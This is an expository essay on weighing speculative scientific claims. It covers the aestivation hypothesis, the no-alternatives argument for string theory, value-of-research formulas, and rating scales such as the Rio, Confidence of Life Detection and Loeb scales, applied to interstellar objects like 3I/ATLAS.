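The aestivation hypothesis is named after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that we see no aliens because the old civilisations are asleep until the universe gets colder in the far future. Unlike a bare claim that aliens are hiding, their hypothesis includes a motive that physicists can check.

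The motive is cheap computing. Whenever a computer erases one bit of information, it must spend at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, where T is the temperature of the surroundings that take up the waste heat and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, so that every step could be undone, but it still has to erase bits to correct errors and clear memory. The coldest natural surroundings will eventually be the cosmic background radiation, which is now at 2.7 kelvin. At that temperature, a joule pays for at most about 4 × 10^22 erasures. In about 1.4 trillion years the background should reach its lowest temperature, some 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, and the same joule will pay for 4 × 10^52. This is a gain of 10^30.

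That figure is an upper limit. Sandberg and colleagues think that a more realistic system would run at about 10^-8 kelvin, because further cooling would no longer prevent errors. By their formula, the gain is a factor of about 300 million, and the universe will be cold enough in about 270 billion years. Someone who wants as much computing as possible and doesn't mind the delay would still benefit from waiting.

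The hypothesis also needs civilisations that are much older than ours, have spread over huge regions, can act together and can defend what they hold. Some of them must choose to sleep, and their sleep must be nearly invisible. Astronomers can test the last assumption by looking for signs that sleeping civilisations are keeping their fuel from drifting away. These civilisations could leave the stars burning, since a typical star turns less than a thousandth of its mass into light over its lifetime. But they would want to stop galaxies from losing gas and stars in collisions, and to stop the expansion of the universe from carrying most other galaxies permanently out of reach.

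Efforts to prevent these losses would be easy to see. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that steering a galaxy away from a collision over a billion years would give off as much light as 500 trillion Suns. Their own rocket formula seems to give only 10 to 15 trillion, but even that is hundreds of times brighter than the Milky Way. Pulling in matter from outside the home galaxy cluster would also be very visible. Astronomers have seen neither, so any sleepers must either care only about their own neighbourhood or not mind losing touch with distant colonies.

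Sandberg and colleagues suggest looking for a shortage of processes that waste matter, such as the formation of very heavy stars, which end as black holes, and for galaxy clusters more massive than standard cosmology predicts. One of the three conceded in a blog post, *Hidden universal expansion*, that even sleeping civilisations should have machines gathering gas and keeping stars from drifting out of galaxies. No sign of this has been found, which is evidence against the hypothesis, but only against versions in which the sleepers conserve matter that carefully.

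Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the motive for aestivation. Erasing a bit moves a fixed amount of entropy, or disorder, out of the computer's memory. Sandberg and colleagues in effect assumed that this entropy can only go into the cosmic background, which makes the background's temperature decisive. But anything that is not yet in equilibrium can also take up entropy.

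Suppose a civilisation has a kilogram of water at 90 °C and another at 10 °C. An ideal engine running on the difference can erase bits and put their entropy into the cooler water, until both are at 50 °C. The number of bits it can erase is

N = (S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the entropy of the water at the start and S_max its entropy once the temperatures are equal. This comes to about 7 × 10^24 bits. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula, so the answer is the same today as in a trillion years. The civilisation also gives up nothing by starting now, because it still has the water at 50 °C and can use it against a colder sky later.

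Waiting helps only once a civilisation has used up every such difference within reach. Even then, it could trap some of the background radiation in a box and use that as a new cold reservoir. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has no reason to sleep until it controls and has exhausted all the matter it can get. This gives civilisations an incentive to spread and stay active, which makes the silence more puzzling.

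Hanson adds in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that computers waste less when they run slowly. Aliens might therefore choose to be slow, but they should still start as soon as possible. They would also need to stay alert for attackers.

Sandberg and colleagues had noted that a ready-made store of order could be used instead of energy to erase information. They presumed that making such a store takes work unless nature supplies it, but Bennett and colleagues answer that today's universe is full of them. Sandberg confirmed that the critics had summarised the argument fairly, but there does not seem to be a published reply. The critics seem to be right on the central point, though they admit that their model leaves out much of cosmology and that a more realistic one might undermine both sides.

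The aestivation hypothesis lost support through an objection to its reasoning, without any new telescope observations. Suppose someone first thought there was a 1 in 2 chance that old, widespread civilisations would all be asleep, then lowered it to 1 in 100 after reading the objection. For that person, the silence we observe now cuts the odds that such civilisations exist by a factor of 100 instead of 2. Some might still sleep for other reasons, but the argument no longer explains why all of them would.

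### When nobody can think of a rival

Schmidt and Frank refused to count a lack of other ideas as support for an ancient industry, but many physicists count it as support for string theory. String theory says that particles are tiny vibrating strings in a space with extra dimensions, and it is a candidate for a single theory of gravity and the other forces. Its characteristic effects should appear only at energies far beyond any existing accelerator, and *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) describes it as still without empirical confirmation. Its supporters trust it partly because decades of work have produced no other theory that does the same job.

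In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2014), Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger tried to prove that failing to find alternatives to a theory is a legitimate reason to have more confidence in it. They call a theory adequate if it agrees with all past and future observations. An alternative is a theory that solves the same problem and fits the same data, but predicts something different for future experiments. Theories that differ only in the value of a parameter count as one. F is the fact that scientists have looked hard for an alternative and found none.

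Their proof has two steps. The fewer alternatives there are, the more likely a search is to come up empty, so F makes a small number more probable. And the fewer alternatives there are, the more likely it is that the theory scientists happened to find is the right one. Given some mild conditions, it follows that

P(adequate | F) > P(adequate).

This holds even for someone who thinks there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as they are not certain. The original proof assumed that the number of alternatives is independent of how hard the problem is, but Herzberg (2014), in *A note on “The no alternatives argument”*, showed that the argument works without this assumption.

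van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof cannot persuade anyone who does not already accept that a theory can gain support without data of its own. But anyone who thinks theorists' failure to find rival theories is irrelevant has to hold one of two beliefs that are hard to defend, either that theorists would be just as likely to find no rivals if there were a thousand as if there were none, or that the number of rivals has no bearing on whether the theory is right.

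How much F supports the theory depends partly on s, which here is the chance that theorists would have found a rival by now if one existed. Failing to find one is a null result, so it multiplies the odds that rivals exist by 1 − s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory has either no alternatives or nine. If it has none, it is adequate, and if it has nine, each of the ten theories is equally likely to be the adequate one. The table shows how probable the theory is before and after a fruitless search.

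| Chance beforehand that there are no alternatives | Theory adequate, before the search | After, if the problem is hard (s = 0.1) | After, if hard and easy are equally likely | After, if the problem is easy (s = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 55 per cent | 57 per cent | 72 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 20 per cent | 28 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 11 per cent | 11 per cent | 12 per cent | 55 per cent |

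Failure to find an alternative to a theory can support it even if nobody knows how many alternatives exist. But the support is strong only if theorists would probably have found an alternative had there been one, and it also depends heavily on the probability assigned beforehand to there being none. If that probability is 10 per cent and we have no idea how hard the problem is, the failure raises the theory's probability from 19 to 28 per cent, and the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 89 per cent. Dawid and colleagues admit that this failure may support "the problem is too complicated for us" more than it supports the theory.

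Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, argued that F gives significant support only if the starting probabilities for the number of alternatives are "gerrymandered", or adjusted implausibly. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that the required probabilities are plausible in a successful research field. They disagree about which row of the table to start from. A field's past success is a reason to start higher, if the new theory resembles the old ones.

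### Ellis and Silk against string theory's defenders

The cosmologists Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, accused Dawid of "moving the goalposts". They argued that belief in a theory should grow when observations support it, and that conclusions drawn from mathematics need not apply to the real world. Experiments have refuted many beautiful theories, including one that unified three of the four forces. "We cannot know that there are no alternative theories," they wrote, since we may not have found them. They also questioned whether we need a theory of all the forces, because gravity may be a different kind of thing from the other three. In their view, a theory is scientific only if its supporters can say what evidence would make them give it up.

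Experiments have some bearing on string theory because it relies on supersymmetry, which implies that every known kind of particle has a heavier partner. The Large Hadron Collider had found no partners when Ellis and Silk wrote, but they pointed out that supporters could always say the partners were too heavy for it to produce.

Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, replies that the dispute is partly about the meaning of "confirmed". Physicists often use the word to mean established beyond reasonable doubt, while philosophers mean only that a claim has become more probable. He grants that arguments of this kind have never settled a question in any science, and he expects that only experiments will. He also agrees that the failure to find alternatives is not significant by itself. These points concede a good deal to Ellis and Silk, but the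 two sides still disagree about whether physicists may hold, before any test, that string theory is probably right rather than merely possible.

Dawid gives two further arguments that claims may gain support without a direct test. The first is that string theory has explained things it was not designed to explain, such as the entropy of black holes. The second is that earlier theories in particle physics that also lacked known rivals later passed their tests. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) reports that at least two of the three arguments must hold together to give significant support, and Dawid thinks string theory needs all three.

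The record of earlier theories matters most, because it is the only way to estimate s. Astronomers searching for Planet Nine could check how many known asteroids their method recovered. Theorists have no set of known alternatives to recover, but they can check how often a theory without rivals turned out to be right. The best example is the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles can have mass. Physicists were convinced of it for decades before the Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson in 2012, because nothing else seemed able to account for the data. They trusted only the general mechanism, not any detailed version of it.

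But such a record is short, and it depends on which theories are included. If four earlier theories had no known rivals and all four passed their tests, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 5 in 6 chance of passing. Adding three theories that also had no known rivals but failed lowers the chance to 5 in 9. Newton's theory of gravity had no serious rival for about two centuries before Einstein's replaced it. Dawid could reply that he claims only that a theory is viable within a given range of experiments, as Newton's still is for most purposes. For string theory, though, experiments cannot currently reach the range that matters most.

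The earlier theories may also be too unlike string theory to serve as precedents. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) finds general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics awkward precedents. Mercury's orbit, for example, supported general relativity from the start. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) finds a similar mismatch for naturalness, the principle that a good theory should not need improbably precise adjustments. The principle's real successes support a version of it that was already well founded, not the version in dispute.

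The number of alternatives also depends on the problem they are supposed to solve. String theory has few or no rivals as a quantum theory uniting all four forces, but it has several as a quantum theory of gravity alone, such as loop quantum gravity, which treats space as made of discrete pieces. Ellis and Silk's doubt about whether the forces need uniting is therefore a stronger objection than their remark that alternatives may be undiscovered, because the theorem already allows for undiscovered ones.

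Supporters of many speculative theories cannot use the no-alternatives argument. Superdeterminism, for example, is the idea that quantum events look random only because the experimenters' choices and the particles' properties were correlated from the start. According to *The burden of Fundamentality* (2026), superdeterminism's supporters have not yet shown what it would achieve or how it compares with other research programmes, so they are far from able to claim that there is no alternative.

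Physicists can strengthen the argument that a theory has no alternatives by searching harder for alternatives. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) criticises Dawid's three arguments and recommends that researchers develop many rival theories. One systematic way to find rivals is to take a theorem that singles out a theory, drop its assumptions one at a time and see what other theories become possible. *Conventionalism in general relativity?* (2026) proposes this for theories of space and time, but warns that the known theories are unlikely to be the only ones.

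If a search that finds no rival raises a theory's probability, a search that finds one must lower it. In the example that ended at 28 per cent, finding a single genuine alternative would cut the theory's chance of being adequate to 10 per cent, without any experiment.

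## Deciding whether a claim deserves further work

Even if string theorists and their critics agreed on how probable the theory is, they would still have to decide how many people should work on it. A claim with a 10 per cent chance of being right may deserve years of work, and one with a 90 per cent chance may deserve none if checking it would teach us little. Philosophers have proposed general rules for such choices, and astronomers have devised rating scales for strange signals and objects, partly to help them decide which to study further.

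### Test first what is cheap

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce observed that hypotheses come in great numbers, while checking any one of them is "so very costly in time, energy, and money". He wanted scientists to treat research as an economic problem. In *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models*, King (2025) reports that the philosopher McKaughan reads Peirce as advising scientists to prioritize a hypothesis if testing it would be easy, informative and potentially interesting. Even an improbable hypothesis can meet these conditions.

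The order of the tests matters too. Suppose astronomers have two tests for recognising an ordinary comet. One takes an hour and recognises half of them, and the other takes 10 hours and recognises 90 per cent. If they start with the quick test and use the slow one only when the quick one fails, they need 6 hours per comet on average. In the opposite order they need 10.1 hours.

Laudan distinguished pursuing a theory from accepting it. He worried that if scientists worked only on the best-supported theory, no new theory could ever gather support, so he proposed that they may always pursue the approach that is currently solving problems fastest. For example, when John Dalton proposed his atomic theory, chemists had a rival theory with a century of successes behind it. But Dalton's theory implied that elements combine in fixed proportions, which gave chemists many new things to measure.

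Laudan's rule gives no reason to be the first to work on a theory, since a new theory has no record of solving problems. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer 2026) adds that the verdict depends on the period chosen. Particle physics looks stagnant if we count from the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, and very successful if we include the twentieth century. Slow progress may also just mean that few people are working on a theory. General relativity stagnated from about 1925 to 1955, when it was outside the mainstream of physics, and then revived.

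Rune Nyrup returned to Peirce's economics in 2015 and treated pursuit as a decision under uncertainty. In its simplest form,

value of pursuing = expected gain in knowledge − cost,

where the expected gain is the worth of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. King objects that nobody can supply real values, and that the things he cares about most, such as how novel an idea is and how easily it can be tested, disappear into the estimate. Fischer agrees that precise scores are out of reach, but points out that the formula still settles the easy cases. For example, if two projects promise the same gain, scientists should choose the cheaper one.

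### Promising ideas and promising experiments

Duerr and Fischer estimate the gain from pursuing an idea, and the mental effort it would take, from the qualities of the idea itself. The expected gain is large if the idea would probably explain a lot, connect facts that seemed unrelated and lead to new predictions. Pursuing it takes little effort if it is simple, fits with what scientists already know and suggests what to do next. Duerr and Fischer leave the weighing to a well-informed and impartial scientist, who should check the weights against widely admired theories, such as relativity. They accept that two such scientists may still disagree.

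By these standards, the claim that 'Oumuamua was a thin sail is more worth pursuing than the bare claim that aliens made it. The sail claim is less probable, but astronomers could check it.

In his 2026 book, Fischer considers experiments, which the earlier paper had set aside. He argues that a theory's promise depends partly on whether anyone can test it at a reasonable cost. With current technology, physicists would need a particle collider about 10 million kilometres in size to reach the energies at which gravity matters, so a theory that depends on such a machine has no realistic prospect of a test. An experiment can also be worth doing for its own sake. Fischer values a clear signal, precise results, direct observation and sensitivity to many kinds of things. The Cambridge telescope found the first pulsars, which nobody was looking for, partly because its recorders could follow unusually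 rapid changes. He also considers money, equipment and the training of researchers.

The two accounts can therefore rank the same project differently. A beautiful theory that nobody can afford to test may do well on the 2025 account, which counts only mental effort, but badly once the cost of testing is included. King objects more directly to the emphasis on beauty. Particle physicists have found no new particles since 2012 and will not have a more powerful collider for decades. He argues that they are right to pursue "ugly" models, which are complicated, narrow and designed to fit, provided that the models are radically new or that existing machines can test them. Duerr and Fischer include testability among the qualities that matter, so the dispute is mostly about how much weight to give each quality. King seems right that this should depend on which instruments are available.

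The best projects teach something whatever the result. Before the Large Hadron Collider started, physicists knew that either finding the Higgs boson or excluding it would be a major result. The proposed Future Circular Collider, which would cost 15 billion Swiss francs, has no such guarantee. King notes that no widely accepted argument places new particles within its reach. Fischer addresses a different criticism, arguing that a decade without discoveries is not a reason to reject the project. The present machine could not have found heavier particles, so its failure to find any is weak evidence about what a more powerful one would find.

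### What a follow-up is worth

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for one more observation of a strange object:

V = p × W + G − C.

Here p is the chance that the observation changes the conclusion, W is the value of that change, G is the ordinary science gained either way, and C is the cost. W, G and C can all be measured in hours on a large telescope.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new interstellar object has a one in a million chance of being artificial, and that a given observation would reveal this one time in ten. The chance p that the observation reveals an artefact is then 1 in 10 million. Suppose also that the value W of finding one is 10 million hours of telescope time, which is more than 3,000 years for a telescope observing 3,000 hours a year. The first term, p × W, is then one hour. A spectrum would also yield plenty of comet science, but a radio search would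 yield little. A half-hour radio search would detect a steady transmitter nearly as often as a five-hour one, so its first term is 0.9 hours.

| Follow-up | Ordinary science (G) | Cost (C) | Value if the prior is 1 in a million | Value if the prior is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-hour spectrum | 6 hours | 5 hours | +2 | +1.01 |
| Five-hour search for radio signals | 0 | 5 hours | −4 | −4.99 |
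| Half-hour search for radio signals | 0 | 0.5 hours | +0.4 | −0.49 |

A spectrum of an interstellar object is worth taking whether or not one suspects alien technology, because it is useful for comet science anyway. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* notes that almost all the observations it recommends are useful for other research, and advises people looking for technology to join observations that comet astronomers are already making. An ordinary low-resolution spectrum, for instance, would reveal a one-watt laser pointed at us from an object four times as far away as the Sun.

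The case for the radio search depends on the prior and on W, and W is easy to abuse. Anyone can justify any test by claiming that success would be worth a billion hours instead of 10 million. One check is to use the same W for every equally important and improbable claim. If the tests this justifies would fill the telescope's schedule many times over, W is too high.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If one radio search in 50 turns up a candidate that takes 20 hours to explain away, false alarms take up an average of 0.4 hours per search, which cancels the whole gain from the half-hour search at the higher prior. Such an effort is plausible, since explaining blc1 meant searching thousands of archived observations. But astronomers also gain practice from a radio search, so its G is not really zero. If that practice is worth an hour, the half-hour search is worthwhile at either prior.

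### When the object is leaving

The philosopher Jamie Shaw has argued that nobody can rank research projects in advance unless a practical need, such as a pandemic, sets a deadline. He cites studies in which reviewers' scores predicted success to some degree over less than five years but not over longer periods. Fischer objects that pure research has deadlines too. For example, an interstellar object's orbit limits how long it can be studied.

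Suppose that taking a five-hour spectrum has a value of +2 for both a strange star and a strange interstellar object. In ten years, a new telescope will take the same spectrum in half the time, raising the value to +4.5. If the delay does little harm, astronomers should wait for the new telescope to observe the star. They should observe the interstellar object now because it will be gone by then. But a deadline doesn't make a test worth doing if it otherwise wouldn't be. The five-hour radio search has a value of −4 whether or not the object is leaving.

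The deadline does increase G, because the data may answer questions that nobody has asked yet. For example, nobody can now look for water vapour from 'Oumuamua.

Some tests can be done only during a small part of an object's visit. *Technosignature Searches* recommends measuring an object's colour and its heat before the Sun warms it, and searching for radio signals when it is closest to Earth. Changes in brightness can also help show whether an object reflects sunlight or produces its own light, but only early on. Far from the Sun, an object that reflects sunlight becomes about 16 times fainter when its distance doubles, whereas an object lit by its own lamps becomes only 4 times fainter. Once gas and dust surround the object, its brightness changes for other reasons and the test is nearly useless. This favours cheap, early measurements of every new interstellar object, before anyone knows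 which ones are strange.

### Scales for signals and for signs of life

The Rio Scale is for claims to have detected an extraterrestrial civilisation. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018) defines the original scale as running from 1 to 10 and multiplying a claim's credibility by the level of its consequences. The revised version, Rio 2.0, has the same form:

R = Q × δ,

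where Q stands for the consequences and δ for the credibility. Assessors ask whether others can study the signal and observe it again, whether the instrument could have produced it, and how likely it is to be a technosignature. A signal that others can observe again moves up, and one that looks like interference moves down.

Sheikh and colleagues used the Rio Scale to rate blc1, the signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri that turned out to be interference. They got a credibility, δ, of 0.00001, so it scored 0. They complained that the scale has no fine gradations between 0 and 1, which is a serious fault for anyone choosing what to observe next. With Q at most 10, any signal with a credibility below 10 per cent scores less than 1, and nearly every candidate astronomers have to decide about is in that range. The scale is more useful for telling the public how much a well-checked claim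 matters.

James Green of NASA and colleagues proposed the Confidence of Life Detection scale in 2021 for signs of life of any kind. Arthur, Nicholson and Mayne applied it to phosphine on Venus in *Life on the Edge* (2025).

| Level | What it requires | Phosphine on Venus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A signal that living things are known to produce | Passed |
| 2 | No contamination | Passed with caution, since some astronomers dispute the detection |
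| 3 | A way for life to produce the signal in that environment | Passed |
| 4 | No plausible source among the known lifeless ones | Arguably passed |
| 5 | A second, independent sign of life | Not passed |
| 6 | Later observations that rule out explanations proposed after the announcement | Not passed |
| 7 | Follow-up observations of behaviour predicted for life there | Not passed |

A case moves up a level when new observations meet the next requirement. It can also move down without new observations, because level 4 covers only the non-biological sources people have thought of. If a chemist describes a new one that would produce phosphine on Venus, the phosphine case falls back to level 3.

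Level 4 of 7 is not a probability, though it sounds like better than even odds. Suppose that the prior for life in the clouds of Venus is 1 in 10,000, and that phosphine would appear half the time if there were life and 1 per cent of the time if there were none. Detecting phosphine would then have a Bayes factor of 50, which would raise the odds of life to only about 1 to 200. Arthur and colleagues warn of a similar confusion at level 2, where readers may mistake confidence that the gas is present for confidence that life is. For example, in 2025 astronomers reported possible signs of dimethyl sulfide on the planet K2-18b and linked the gas to life. Others disputed the signal itself, and researchers had already found ways to make the gas without life.

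A workshop of 125 scientists preferred a set of questions to a numbered scale. *Community Report From the Biosignatures Standards of Evidence Workshop* (Meadows, Graham and colleagues, 2022) asks whether the signal is real, whether scientists have identified it correctly, whether something lifeless could produce it, whether life would be likely to produce it there, and whether independent evidence supports the same conclusion. Researchers may take the questions in any order, but the report recommends being nearly certain about the first two before many people work on the rest. This matches Peirce's advice, since checking one's own data costs much less than launching a mission.

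Arthur and colleagues concentrate on eliminating false positives, because nobody knows much about what alien life must do. Meadows and colleagues instead want scientists to test life as an explanation in its own right, rather than fall back on it when other explanations fail. Calculating a Bayes factor requires the probability of the observation both with and without life, so Meadows and colleagues are right in principle, though the probability without life is usually easier to estimate.

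### The Loeb Scale

Loeb suggested a scale for interstellar objects in an essay in July 2025, and he and two psychologists set it out in *The Loeb Scale* the following month. They modelled it on the Torino Scale, which rates the danger from asteroids that might hit the Earth.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits known natural behaviour |
| 1 | Small departures, probably natural |
| 2 | One major anomaly in path, composition or shape |
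| 3 | Several lasting anomalies, a push far stronger than escaping gas could supply, and no satisfactory natural explanation |
| 4 | Level 3, plus features weakly consistent with technology, such as an odd shape or an orbit close to the planets' plane |
| 5 | Strong signs of technology that no longer works, such as a substantial push without any gas or dust |
| 6 | Signs of working technology, such as signals, manoeuvres or the release of smaller objects |
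| 7 | Level 6, plus responses to observers, signals of unknown purpose, or unclear or hostile intent |
| 8 | Confirmed technology that will not hit the Earth |
| 9 | Confirmed technology that will hit the Earth, with regional damage |
| 10 | Confirmed technology that will hit the Earth, with global damage |

Loeb and his co-authors put 2I/Borisov at level 0 and both 'Oumuamua and 3I/ATLAS at level 4. These ratings are hard to derive from the criteria. To reach level 3, an object has to satisfy the lower levels in turn and show an unexplained push. Nobody had measured any push on 3I/ATLAS as of August 2025, so on a literal reading it should have stopped at level 2. 'Oumuamua had a push without visible gas or dust, which is one of the criteria for level 5. The criteria contain no numbers, so two careful astronomers could easily give the same object different ratings.

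The Torino Scale does not have this problem, because it uses the probability and energy of an impact, and astronomers can estimate both. They cannot make a comparable calculation of how strange an interstellar object is, since only three are known. *Technosignature Searches* calls a scale for interstellar objects "premature" for this reason. Trivedi and Loeb later turned the Loeb Scale's levels into a numerical score, and *Evolving the Loeb Scale* (2025) describes a version that updates as data arrive but lets earlier anomalies continue to affect the score. This makes sense for noisy measurements, but mistaken ones, such as the 20-kilometre diameter that helped 3I/ATLAS reach level 4, should drop out completely.

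### What a level 4 rating means

Konrad Szocik and Loeb explain how to use the scale in *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026). Loeb devised the scale, so the paper is partly a defence of his own work, but it is more cautious than much of what he said in public. Szocik and Loeb write that the levels do not measure the probability that an object is artificial. Level 4 means that astronomers should plan observations that could distinguish between possible explanations, and preserve and share their data. Before observing, they should specify the main anomaly, the leading natural explanations and any testable technological explanation. A high score alone cannot justify an expensive campaign, because astronomers must also consider the cost, the expected information and what else they could do with the time.

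This advice is sound and close to the formula above, but it came in 2026, after the public argument about 3I/ATLAS had mostly been about a percentage. By October 2025, two months after the rating, Loeb was giving a 30 to 40 per cent chance that the object was not fully natural. Anyone who saw both numbers could easily have read level 4 out of 10 as 40 per cent, especially since the scale runs from natural objects at 0 to confirmed technology at 8 and above. Szocik and Loeb warn that presenting a score as the likelihood of aliens causes false alarms and damages the field's credibility. It would be safer to replace the number with an instruction, such as "take spectra before the object passes the Sun".

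The rating of 3I/ATLAS does not seem to have wasted much telescope time. The radio searches took about a dozen hours in all, and most other telescopes were observing the object as a comet and would have done so anyway. Later ratings may waste more. Two of the first three interstellar objects reached level 4, so by Laplace's rule the next one has a 3 in 5 chance of doing so. If the Rubin Observatory finds 50, about 30 would call for special campaigns. At 100 hours each, a figure invented for illustration, the campaigns would take 3,000 hours, or a full year of one large telescope. The rating cannot help astronomers decide which objects to observe when most of them reach level 4.

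Independent ratings would also help. According to *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025), the rules that radio searchers first adopted in 1989 ask the discoverers of a candidate signal to check it with other groups before announcing a detection. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) describes a task group that has been revising those rules since 2022. Loeb and his co-authors propose that the International Astronomical Union set up a working group to refine their scale. That group could also rate objects, so that the people who think an object may be artificial do not score it.

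### When to stop

Fischer gives two reasons to end an experiment: it has answered the question, or an answer has become too unlikely to justify the cost. In particle physics, for example, a discovery is announced when chance alone would produce such a result less than about once in 3 million times, and after that more data are useful only for studying the new particle. Similarly, Szocik and Loeb would withdraw special priority from an interstellar object when natural explanations adequately account for the observations, or when further work is unlikely to produce useful evidence.

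By the formula, astronomers should stop when even the best remaining observation has a negative value, regardless of the hours they have already spent. Suppose that each radio search takes half an hour, has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a transmitter if there is one, and yields no other science. If the first search is worth one hour, each failure lowers the value of the next by a tenth. After seven failures, the eighth search is worth 0.48 hours, which is less than the half hour it takes. If the searches all cover the same frequencies, astronomers should stop sooner.

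Other evidence can end the search much faster. Telescopes found ordinary cometary gases around 3I/ATLAS in August 2025. If a spacecraft were only a hundredth as likely as a comet to give off such gases, the value an observation gets from the chance of finding technology would fall from one hour to about a hundredth of an hour. Comet astronomers would still have good reason to observe the object, but special searches for technology would not be justified. Szocik and Loeb accept that later observations established cometary activity, and say that priorities must stay open to revision. They repeat the rating of 4 without giving a new one, although by their own rule the special priority seems to have expired.

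*Technosignature Searches* recommends continuing to look for technology even on an object that behaves like a comet, because a probe could be sitting on it and a single observation may miss an intermittent signal. Continuing is reasonable if the search uses data that others are collecting anyway, since it then takes almost no extra effort. But these reasons are a poor argument for separate telescope time, because they would apply equally to every comet in the Solar System.

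Astronomers can stop investigating a claim more easily if they have agreed beforehand on when to stop. In the first week after discovering an interstellar object, they could list the observations they want, set a maximum number of hours for special searches, and state which results would end those searches. They should also state what would be enough to reopen the case, such as a confirmed narrowband signal from the object. Another coincidence in its orbit would not be enough, because they already had the orbit when they made the list.
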